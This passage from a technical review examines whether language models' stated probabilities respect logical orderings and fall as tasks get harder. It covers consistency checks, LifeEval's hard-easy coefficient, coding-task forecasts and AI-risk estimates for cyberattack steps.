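A violation counts if v exceeds 2.58 × σ, where σ = 1/√n. Paleka and colleagues set σ to 0.05, which corresponds to 400 simulations, so the cut-off is 0.129. The factor of 2.58 comes from a two-sided test at the 1% level. An ordering can fail in only one direction, so the test is stricter than the 1% level about declaring a violation. Paleka and colleagues leave other factors for one-sided checks to future work.

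| Pair (should be lower, should be higher) | Guaranteed profit (fails at 0.01) | Noise-scaled score (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 3 and 2, if nested: 0.75, 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| Tasks 5 and 4, if nested: 0.45, 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.072 |
| World Cup: 0.50, 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Near zero: 0.06, 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.193 |

The two metrics agree on all four pairs because Paleka and colleagues chose σ to match the arbitrage cut-off in simple cases.

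This score assumes a hypothetical amount of noise, σ. Paleka and colleagues say that σ sets how strict the test is and does not estimate how much any particular model varies. A model that gives exactly 0.75 and 0.70 every time violates the ordering consistently, yet it passes. A confidence estimated by sampling 20 answers is much noisier than the standard σ assumes, so a tester could set σ to 1/√20, or about 0.22, which raises the cut-off to 0.58. For stated probabilities, the spread of the model's own repeated answers is a better guide to σ than any fixed value.

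### Matching the statistic to the question

The results below are for the estimates 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.45.

| Question | Statistic | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the order wrong? | Violations over all pairs, with ties counted separately | 2 of 10, no ties | Size of the errors; weakness on tasks of similar difficulty |
| Does the model separate tasks of similar difficulty? | Violations over neighbouring pairs | 2 of 4 | One task far out of place |
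| How large are the errors? | Mean violation over all pairs | 0.01 | Saturation; a few large errors among many correct pairs |
| Does the overall ranking match? | Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho | 0.6 or 0.8 | Size of the gaps between estimates |
| Is there any trend across independent groups? | Jonckheere–Terpstra test | 8 pairs in order against 5 expected; exact p = 11.7% | Steps in the wrong direction |
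| Is there any trend across matched sets? | Page's test | Needs at least two sets | Steps in the wrong direction |
| How far must the estimates move to fit the order? | Isotonic regression | Four estimates move by 0.025 | Which estimate, or which ranking, is at fault |
| Could random variation explain the violations? | Noise floor | About 1.4 of 10 pairs, if each estimate comes from 20 answers | Errors that the model makes every time |
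| Would other tasks give the same result? | Bootstrap over tasks | Too few tasks | Bias in how the tester chose the tasks |
| How incoherent are estimates for nested events? | Guaranteed profit | 0.003 for each reversed pair, if nested | Whether the violation is stable |
| Is a reversal larger than a fixed allowance for noise? | Noise-scaled score | 0.079 and 0.072, against a cut-off of 0.129 | The model's actual noise |

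## Do models respect orderings that follow from logic?

Models often violate orderings that follow from logic. In four studies of such orderings, the failure rate ranged from about 5% to 55%, depending on the model and the method. But the studies define failure differently, and some of the failures come from ties, unstable answers or orderings that logic doesn't require.

### Forecasts of quantities

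The earliest of these tests, by Fluri and colleagues in 2023, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast quantities rather than probabilities. The models forecast 50 quantities for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, reasoning step by step before answering. Each quantity can move in only one direction. They included sports records and running totals, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest.

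The containment rule applies here too. If the 100-metre record is 9.5 seconds or less by 2028, it will still be so by 2032. The probability that the record reaches any given time therefore can't be lower for 2032 than for 2028, and the median forecast for the record can't be higher. A model that forecasts 9.50 seconds for 2028 and 9.55 for 2032 has made an error, even if both numbers are only best guesses.

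GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 21 of the 50 questions (42%) and GPT-4 on 8 (16%). A violation was strong if its score, which is based on Spearman's rho, exceeded 0.2. A forecast that stays level for some years and otherwise moves in the right direction scores at most 0.15, so a strong violation needs at least one reversal. The share of questions with any reversal was probably higher, because swapping the values for two neighbouring years scores only 0.05.

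### Questions that imply other questions

Paleka and colleagues tested probabilities directly in 2024. For their consequence check, GPT-4o wrote a second question based on a forecasting question, so that the second answer must be "yes" if the first is. A "yes" to the first question therefore can't be more probable than a "yes" to the second.

The check works only if the implication is valid, so another call to GPT-4o reviewed each pair. It had to reject a pair if the two questions meant the same thing, if the implication needed an extra assumption, or if the second question was merely vaguer. In one valid example from its instructions, an epidemic that infects more than 15 people per 100,000 also infects more than 10. In an invalid example, "at least half the world's population will live in Asia" is taken to imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", which requires an assumption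 about the size of the world's population.

For each check, the researchers used 200 sets of questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 300 based on news articles. These questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave another 300 sets, about events up to 2028, only to GPT-4o. The forecasters answered each question separately. A pair failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, which requires a reversal of about ten percentage points when the probabilities are near 50%.

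The table shows the failure rates. The paraphrase column gives half the share of reworded questions on which the forecaster's two estimates differed by more than the same cut-off.

| Forecaster | Questions | Consequence check | Half of paraphrase failures | Conjunction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting sites | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| o1-mini | News articles | 18% | 26.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | News articles | 10% | 13.5% | 20% |
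| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | Events up to 2028 | 7% | 18.5% | 23% |

The paraphrase column shows roughly how many consequence failures unstable answers could produce. On the news questions, o1-mini's estimates for two wordings of the same question differed by more than the cut-off 53% of the time. About half of those pairs, or 26.5% of all pairs, would have failed a check that required the first wording's estimate to be no higher than the second's. The same instability would produce about the same failure rate on the consequence check if the two events in each pair were about equally likely, and a lower rate if the broader event was clearly more likely.

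None of the failure rates for consequence is higher than the corresponding figure for paraphrases. Sensitivity to wording could therefore explain many of the failures, so they don't show that the models misunderstand implication. But sensitivity to wording is also a logical error, because two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.

o1-mini's failures were also substantial. Its guaranteed profit averaged 0.03 over all the news pairs, including those that passed, which implies that the average failure was equivalent to a reversal of roughly 30 to 40 points in the middle of the scale, or a smaller one near 0 or 1. A few extreme estimates could have raised the average. For GPT-4o-mini, the average profit was only 0.005.

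The conjunction check is harder to interpret because a model can fail it in two ways. Given its estimates for the separate events, its estimate that both will happen can be too high or too low. Only the first error breaks an ordering. GPT-4o's 23% includes both errors, so it isn't directly comparable with its 7% on the consequence check.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent. They had it forecast a question together with a negated or reworded version, adjusted the estimates to agree, and repeated the procedure on the results. After four rounds using both negated and reworded versions, consequence failures on the news questions fell from 10% to 0%. Neither adjustment uses the ordering between a narrower and a broader event, so the drop supports the idea that unstable answers caused most of the failures.

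Failures on the conjunction check, however, rose from 20% to 39%. The negations seem to be responsible. Failures fell to 12% when the researchers used only reworded questions and rose to 65% when they used only negated ones. The model may treat "not both" as "neither" and so give it too low a probability. Adjusting for that answer would push the estimate for "both" too high.

### Narrower and broader claims

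Freedman and Toni (2025) tested claims about the world in general instead of future events. They asked GPT-4o for claims with a given chance of being true, from 10% to 90%, and kept 517 of the 800 it produced. GPT-4o then wrote a narrower and a broader version of each claim, and the researchers checked these by hand. They wanted the versions to be fairly close in probability. The comparison would be too easy if, for example, the narrower version of a claim about left-handed people added that they are also more than twice as tall as right-handed people.

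They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and tested the models on the other 400, except for GPT-4o, which cost more to run and was tested on 100 of them. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024. Each estimate was the average of five answers. The table shows how often the estimates were in the right order, with ties counted as wrong.

| | Narrower claim lower | Broader claim higher |
|---|---|---|
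| Average of seven models | 58% | 72% |
| Gemma 7B (lowest) | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 74% |

The average model violated the ordering in 42% of the comparisons with narrower claims, counting ties as violations. However, rounding alone can produce a tie when two claims are close in probability.

Another of the study's methods averages the five numbers that the model is most likely to write next, weighted by their probabilities, instead of averaging five written answers. In one example, a model puts about 80% on "95" and 18% on "90", and the weighted average is 94. These averages rarely tie, and they contain less random variation than five sampled answers.

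With this method and the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 63% to 71% on narrower claims and from 77% to 83% on broader ones. GPT-4o's rose from 66% to 76% and from 74% to 83%. Some of the original failures therefore came from coarse or noisy answers. The remaining failure rates of 17% to 29% better reflect how often these two models really reversed the order, although some of those reversals may be tiny. Freedman and Toni could not apply the method to the smaller models because they didn't reliably answer with only a number.

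The sizes of the errors also suggest that ties were common. The larger models failed less often than the smaller ones, but their errors were larger when they did. On broader claims, Gemma 7B failed far more often than GPT-4o but had a smaller average error. Many ties among Gemma 7B's failures would explain this, because a tie counts as a failure with an error of zero.

### Two-part questions

Matta and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the violations expose incoherent beliefs. The main model they tested was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model. They sampled 1,500 questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each combine several facts from Wikipedia. They compared the model's confidence on a full two-part question with its confidence on the second part after they supplied the correct answer to the first.

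The researchers measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that fell in the largest group. On 31.0% of the questions, this confidence was higher for the full question than for the supposedly easier second part.

The researchers also asked the model, after each answer, for the probability that the answer was correct. They then used the highest of the 16 stated probabilities for each question. Here the violation rate was only 4.9%. (They give this figure for stated probabilities and P(True) together, but the numbers next to it are those for stated probabilities.)

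The stated probabilities were saturated, so the lower rate isn't a sign of coherence. If nearly every estimate is close to 0 or 100%, the highest of 16 will usually be close to 100% for both questions. The two maximums then tie or differ very little, even if the model is much better at one question than the other.

These stated probabilities also failed to add up correctly. Only one answer to a factual question can be right, so the probabilities of the different answers should sum to 1. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the total differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. The model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Its stated probabilities also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for sampled confidence.

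The estimates with fewer violations were therefore the less informative ones. But it doesn't follow that the 31% measures incoherence.

### Can the supplied answer explain the 31%?

As the film example showed, learning the first answer can lower a coherent model's confidence. But there is a limit to how far it can fall, which depends on how surprising the supplied answer is. Let c be the model's confidence on the full question, and let q be the probability it gave to the correct first answer before seeing it. The probability that the model's full answer and this first answer are both right is at least c + q − 1. Dividing by q gives the lowest probability that the full answer can have once the model learns the first one. Confidence can therefore fall by at most

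c − (c + q − 1)/q = (1 − q)(1 − c)/q

In the film example, c is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so the limit is 90 points and the drop from 90% to 50% is coherent. If the model had instead given the correct director a 95% chance and been 80% confident on the full question, the limit would be about one point, and a 40-point drop would be a real violation.

Matta and colleagues could apply this limit to their own data, because they measured the model's confidence in the correct first answer for another part of their study. Without the limit, the 31% is only the share of questions on which confidence fell, and an unknown number of those drops are compatible with coherent beliefs.

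The same problem affects their conjunction test, which multiplies the model's confidence in the correct first answer by its confidence in the second part and compares the product with its confidence on the full question. In the film example, the product is 10% × 50% = 5% and confidence on the full question is 90%, so a coherent model has a mismatch of 85 points. The average mismatch of 26 points for sampled confidence therefore isn't clear evidence of incoherence either.

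An appendix to the study describes the pairs differently, as the full question and its *first* part. No ordering follows from logic for those pairs either. If a model splits its probability between two directors who were both born in Paris, it should be more confident of the birthplace than of the director.

### Can sampling noise explain it?

With only 16 answers per question, chance alone will reverse many pairs. Suppose a model's true sampled confidence is 75% on the second part and 70% on the full question, which is the right order. About 30% of such pairs would come out reversed, close to the study's 31%. If both true values were close to 100%, most pairs would be tied. The share of pairs reversed by chance therefore depends on how confidence was distributed across the questions, and it could be anywhere from a small part of the 31% to most of it.

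Matta and colleagues argue that noise doesn't cause the difference in confidence between wordings of the same question. They compared results from 4, 8 and 16 answers per question across six models. As the number of answers grew, calibration improved, but the difference rose from 44 to 51 points. They reason that more answers should have reduced the difference if noise had caused it.

This argument concerns wording and calibration, so it doesn't show how ordering violations change as the number of answers grows. Some of the increase also comes from the measure itself. With a single answer, the largest group always contains 100% of the answers, so its share can't differ between two wordings. With four answers, the share is still biased upwards, especially on questions where the model is unsure. More answers reduce this bias and allow differences between wordings to appear.

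The study describes many of the drops as substantial, and noise probably can't explain all of those. Near 75%, the difference between two shares of 16 answers each has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so chance would rarely produce a drop of 40 points. The supplied answers might explain the substantial drops.

Excluding refusals could also affect the number of violations. Suppose the model declines to answer a full question 12 times out of 16, and its other four answers agree. Its sampled confidence is 100%. If it answers the second part all 16 times and 14 answers agree, its confidence there is 88%. The pair counts as a violation even though the model answered the second part four times as often.

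A better test would use only questions whose first part the model almost always gets right. It would also collect at least 64 answers to each question, report refusals separately and check whether the same pairs are reversed in a second set of answers. Any large reversals that remained would be much stronger evidence of incoherence.

### Do newer or reasoning models do better?

GPT-4's 26-percentage-point improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 is the clearest gain from one model to the next in these studies. It is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 questions.

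Reasoning has a less consistent effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the consequence check on 18% of the news pairs, while GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, failed on 10%. But the prompts differed too. GPT-4o-mini replied with only a number, whereas o1-mini wrote out its reasoning and a second model extracted the probability. In Freedman and Toni's study, asking models to think step by step changed the average scores by only about one point. Matta and colleagues found that the same instruction reduced Llama-3-8B's average mismatch on the conjunction test from 24 to 14 points, although a smaller mismatch on that test doesn't necessarily mean more coherent beliefs.

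They also ran the two-part ordering test on five other models, none of them a reasoning model. These models violated the ordering 14% to 40% of the time, compared with 31% for Qwen. The standard errors imply that each rate is based on only 14 to 40 questions. Llama-3-8B had a violation rate of 40% and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had a rate of 28%, but with so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

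The newest of these models are from 2025. Two of the 2026 studies described earlier tested newer models, with mixed results. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, but their score also covers rules of probability other than containment. Filbry and colleagues found frequent failures in separate chats, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B.

These results are based on different questions and scores, so they don't show a trend. It would be fairly easy to make a direct comparison by running the consequence pairs about events up to 2028 on a current model and comparing its failure rate with GPT-4o's 7%. Paleka and colleagues have published the questions. They note that accidental training on them wouldn't automatically invalidate the test, because the dataset contains no outcomes to memorize. The tester would need to remove questions that events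 since October 2024 have settled, because a model that knows the answers would give estimates close to 0 or 100%.

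## Do models lower their probabilities as tasks get harder?

Most models give lower probabilities to harder tasks, but many lower them far too little. The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states the chance that its guess is close. Life tables give the true chance that a guess is close, so LifeEval can measure difficulty directly, while coding and mathematics tests need a substitute such as human solve time.

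### A test with known difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built LifeEval and ran it on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Each of its 808 questions gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age.

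Suppose the person is a man who has reached 25, and the model guesses 78 and states a 35% chance of being within five years. The guess counts as right if he dies at any age from 73 to 83. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2022, out of 100,000 boys born, 97,963 reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The true chance is therefore

(64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963 = 29.4%

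so the stated 35% is about six points too high.

A guess of 85 would have fixed most of this. The average man who reaches 25 dies at about 76, but early deaths pull that average down, and the most common ages at death are in the mid-80s. A guess of 85 has a 34.7% chance of being within five years of his actual age at death, almost matching the stated 35%. The table shows the true chances for this man.

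| Guess must be within | True chance for a guess of 78 | Best guess | True chance for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus the chance that the best guess is correct. For this man, the difficulty falls from 0.90 at one year to 0.14 at twenty years.

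The order between these four questions is a logical one, because a guess that is within one year is also within five. Changing the guess between questions doesn't excuse a violation, because a coherent model would switch only to a guess it considers at least as likely to be right. Difficulty also varies with the age already reached, and there the order comes from the life table. (The table assumes that 2022 death rates continue, so a model that expects medicine to improve could reasonably differ a little.)

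LifeEval should be an easy test of whether a model lowers its probabilities as tasks get harder. The prompt includes how close the guess has to be, within one year or twenty, so the model doesn't have to work out from a task description which question is harder.

### The hard-easy coefficient

To measure how strongly a model reacts to difficulty, Michael and colleagues calculate its overconfidence on each question (the stated probability minus the true chance). They then fit a straight line to overconfidence against difficulty, and the slope is the hard-easy coefficient.

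Write c for the stated probability and d for the difficulty. If the model makes the best guess, its true chance is 1 − d, and

overconfidence = c − (1 − d) = c + d − 1

When difficulty rises by one point, overconfidence therefore rises by one point plus whatever happens to c. If c falls by a full point, the two cancel and the coefficient is 0. If c doesn't move, the coefficient is 1. (This is approximate, because models don't always make the best guess.)

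The coefficient averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models. This means that for each point of added difficulty, the reasoning models lowered their estimates by about 0.83 points on average and the chat models by about 0.27. For the 25-year-old man, narrowing the range from twenty years to one cuts the best achievable chance by 76 points. A model with the average reasoning coefficient would lower its estimate by about 63 points, and a model with the average chat coefficient would lower it by about 20.

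| Model | Year | Type | Hard-easy coefficient | Average stated probability | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 57.2% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Reasoning | 0.092 | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| o3 | 2025 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Chat | 0.192 | 63.6% | 53.8% |
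| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Chat | 0.604 | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Chat | 0.782 | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | Chat | 0.874 | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Chat | 0.941 | 59.9% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 2024 | Chat | 0.996 | 79.8% | 53.0% |

Claude Haiku 3's estimates averaged about 80%, and the coefficient of 0.996 means that they stayed near that level on both easy and hard questions.

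The table doesn't establish that reasoning makes models respond to difficulty, because release year separates the models just as well. Every 2025 model has a coefficient below 0.35, and every 2024 model has one above 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only chat model from 2025, has a coefficient similar to those of the reasoning models.

The labels also may not reliably show which models reasoned at length during the test. On a set of logic questions in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a chat model, got 97% right, the same as o3, while the two Claude models labelled as reasoning models got 42% and 45%. The other chat models got 29% to 38%. So the data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of newer training.

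### Right direction, wrong amount

When the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models stated an average probability of 34.2%, and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Their estimates rose by 46 percentage points while the true chance rose by 82.

These averages are in the right order, so the model would pass an ordering test that compared them. But someone who relied on the 34.2% would expect about one success in three and get about one in ten. If a system sent a question to a person only when the model's stated probability was below 30%, and the model answered 34% on each of the hardest questions, the system would send none of them.

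A model's stated probabilities can be accurate on average even when they don't adjust enough for difficulty. o3's stated probabilities averaged 54.1%, and its true chance averaged 54.2%. But its coefficient of 0.189 shows that it was too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

Some models were more confident on a harder kind of task than on an easier one. Michael and colleagues also gave the models logic questions from the law school entrance test (LSAT) and reading questions from a college entrance test (SAT). GPT-4o answered 36% of the logic questions and 93% of the reading questions correctly, but its average confidence was 86% on logic and 79% on reading. Of the seven models that did much worse on the logic questions, three (GPT-4o and both Llama models) were more confident on them. Only 86 logic questions remained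 after data cleaning, but an accuracy gap of more than 50 points is much too large to be due to chance.

Here the models had to estimate difficulty from the questions alone, and they gave their confidence after writing out some reasoning. A long, orderly argument may raise a model's confidence as much when it leads to a wrong answer as when it leads to the right one.

### Did the models remember the life tables?

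The life tables are public, so models may have seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning behind every LifeEval answer for signs that the model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 22% of answers overall, but in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest coefficients, are therefore also the two most likely to have used the tables.

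Using remembered death rates is a good way to answer the question, but it limits how far the result applies to other tasks, because no table gives an agent's chance of fixing a software bug.

When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of the tables, the average coefficients were almost the same as before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But only 35 to 45 of 751 answers remained for each of the three models that used the tables most, which weakens this evidence. On its 36 remaining answers, o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because 692 of its answers remained. Its coefficient changed only from 0.180 to 0.177, so a model can follow difficulty fairly closely without quoting the tables.

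### The hard-easy effect in people

People, too, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff.

They think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it reflects only part of any change in difficulty. An example shows that this can happen even when someone's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

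Suppose a person faces equal numbers of hard tasks, of which they solve 30%, and easy tasks, of which they solve 90%. They can't see which is which, and their impression is right three times out of four. Of the tasks that *seem* hard, three quarters are hard and one quarter are easy, so the person solves

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%

of them. By the same calculation, they solve 75% of the tasks that seem easy. If they state 45% and 75%, they are perfectly calibrated.

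We can instead sort the tasks by their real difficulty. Three quarters of the hard tasks seem hard and get 45%, and the rest seem easy and get 75%. The average estimate for hard tasks is therefore 52.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. For easy tasks the average is 67.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. Overconfidence rises by 45 points as difficulty rises by 60, so the hard-easy coefficient is 0.75, about the same as the chat models' average.

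A high coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a model is biased. The model may just be unable to tell hard tasks from easy ones, in which case keeping its estimates near the average is sensible.

But this kind of noise can't fully explain the chat models' results. In the example, the average estimate and the average success rate are both 60%, while the chat models stated 66.5% on average when their true chance was 52.8%. When their estimates were sorted by stated probability, the average calibration error was 15 points, whereas the person in the example has none. It is also hard to see how a model could fail to distinguish a prompt that says one year from one that says twenty. Noise is a more plausible explanation for the reasoning models, whose average estimate was within a point of the truth and whose calibration error was under four points.

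Subtracting 14 points from every chat model estimate would correct their average but not change the coefficient. Chat models also rounded 91% of their answers to a multiple of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. The correlation between stated and true chances was 0.48 for chat models and 0.94 for reasoning models, so the chat models' estimates contained much less information about the true chances.

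### Predicting success on coding tasks

LifeEval tests a model's estimates about a guess it has just made. Barkan and colleagues instead asked for estimates before the models attempted a task, using 1,140 short Python tasks from a collection called BigCodeBench. They then had each model attempt the tasks separately. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and were released in 2024 and 2025, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

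Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could distinguish to some extent between tasks they went on to solve and tasks they failed. As general capability increased, the Claude models became less overconfident and better at telling these tasks apart, although most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

This comparison uses the model's own successes and failures, from a single attempt at each task, instead of an outside ranking of difficulty.

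Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their estimates after failing a few times. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for solving a coding task and costing $1 for failing, and chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Although the models saw the results of their earlier attempts, every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

GPT-4.1 (2025) barely changed its estimates and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) became only somewhat less confident, but enough that it was turning down about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Failing lowered its estimates overall but didn't make it better at ranking the tasks it could solve above those it couldn't.

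### Estimates during a long task

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real problem in a software project. The agent could use tools up to 70 times, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The ten configurations covered GPT-4o and o1 from 2024, several later OpenAI models up to GPT-5.1, and Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5.

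An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its estimates should get better at separating success from failure. Only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off) separated the two significantly better at the end than after the first step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

All the Claude Sonnet models became *more* overconfident as they worked through a task. At first their discrimination improved, because their estimates rose quickly on tasks they would solve. But their estimates also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps discrimination was worse than at the start. One possible reason is that an agent's record of completed steps looks like progress even when the work is going wrong.

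Reasoning models did no better than the others here, although they did better on LifeEval. This suggests that their advantage on LifeEval came partly from being able to calculate the probability.

### Asking how hard a task is

A model could also judge difficulty well but be bad at turning that judgment into a probability. One way to check is to ask it for a difficulty rating. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, did this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. The experiment used 38 models from a catalogue that includes 2025 systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

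Each model rated every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. In separate conversations, it attempted each problem ten times, five with a request to explain the answer and five without. Akimitsu divided the ratings into four groups, from easiest to hardest.

| Model's difficulty rating | Share of answers correct | Problems the model never solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
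| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems. Among the rest, their difficulty ratings did little to predict success, and the problems they rated easiest were no easier for them than the next group. The correlation between difficulty rating and success was −0.185, whereas perfect ratings would give a strongly negative correlation. The problems did vary widely in difficulty, with success rates across all models ranging from 0.3% on the hardest to 98.7% on the easiest.

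The weak correlation probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it pools all the models. If one model rates everything around 4 and another rates everything around 8, both could rank the problems perfectly and the pooled correlation would still be weak. The models do seem to use the scale differently, since their average ratings had almost no relation to their accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.07). The pooled figures also don't show whether the 2026 models judged difficulty better than the older ones.

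Another part of the experiment avoids this weakness by comparing each model with itself. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to every problem, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, so the difficulty ratings should have risen, but they fell by 0.18 points on average. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the result rules out all but a tiny increase.

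### Signs of difficulty in a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour may reveal more about a problem's difficulty than its ratings do. Bao and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of other models that fail a problem, then compared this measure with several signals from a single model. The models that gave these signals all date from 2024 and 2025.

One signal is how often the model changes its answer when someone rewords the problem. The researchers wrote seven versions of each problem, for example by rephrasing it, turning it into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese, and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers agreed. On one problem, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed. Qwen3-8B had answered the original version correctly, but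 75% of models failed it.

Other signals were the variety of the model's answers to a repeated question (semantic entropy), the length of its solution, and its uncertainty about each next token (token entropy). The table gives their average rank correlations with difficulty on the two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC.

| Signal | HARP, all problems | HARP, solved problems only | E2H-AMC, all problems | E2H-AMC, solved problems only |
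|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes under rewording | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The columns for solved problems are more interesting because they include only problems the model got right, so its own failures can't produce the correlation. Even among these problems, its answers were less stable and its solutions longer on the ones that other models tended to fail. Correcting for noise in the difficulty ranking raises the correlations for rewording on all problems only to about 0.6 or a little higher, so even the better signals leave much of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

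Some of the instability may come from how missing answers are scored. Bao and colleagues count a missing answer as a disagreement, so a model that fails to produce a readable answer more often on hard problems will look less consistent on them.

The researchers also prompted models to rate each problem's difficulty and to state their uncertainty, both as a number from 0 to 100 and in words such as "very sure". But they treated these self-ratings as auxiliary measures, collected them for only some models and tasks, and left them out of the main comparison. The main results therefore show that the models' behaviour carries information about difficulty, but not that it carries more than their answers to a direct question would.

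Bhattacharyya and colleagues provide some evidence on direct questions. They had 12 models, also from 2024 and 2025, rate themselves from 1 to 10 after each task. For most models, ratings of the effort a task needed or of their own ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Each model's most predictive rating beat confidence by an average of about 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and task difficulty. These averages slightly overstate the benefit because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results.

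Effort ratings were most useful on reasoning tasks, while ratings of ability and confidence did better on tasks that depend on recalling facts. This fits the findings on solution length. When a model rates its effort after answering, the rating can reflect how much it has just written, whereas Akimitsu's models had to assess each problem before working on it.

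## Do risk estimates rise with the AI capability they assume?

Risk estimates mostly rise with the AI capability they assume, but not always. Lorenz and Fritz found that two language models gave an attacker better odds each time the assumed AI could solve a harder task. In a study of cyberattacks by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, some estimates fell as the assumed AI became more capable. The results likely differ in part because Lorenz and Fritz let the models see their earlier answers.

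### What the model has to estimate

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's pilot study with human experts, which Lorenz and Fritz later repeated with language models. The experts were told that an attacker without AI completes a certain attack step 25% of the time. They then estimated the attacker's chance of completing it with each of five AIs, defined by the hardest Cybench task that AI could solve.

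The later studies put this kind of question to a language model playing a security expert. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use five expert profiles, such as a "Red Team Operator" who focuses on what works in practice. The model first analyses the named task and what an AI able to solve it could do. It then sets a plausible range, checks for over- or underconfidence, and gives an estimate. The researchers average the estimates from the five profiles.

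The profiles may affect the estimates less than they seem to. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced five security profiles with five identical expert forecasters, the average estimates changed by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

The risk estimates shouldn't fall as the named task gets harder, because a harder task implies a more capable AI. This is the stipulated ordering discussed earlier, which assumes that the difficulty ranking is shared and that greater capability never hinders the attacker.

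### SaferAI's four validation tests

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues summarized four tests of their estimator and reported favourable results on all four. The summary omits the figures, which are in a technical report by Quarks and colleagues, so it doesn't show how large or regular the effects were.
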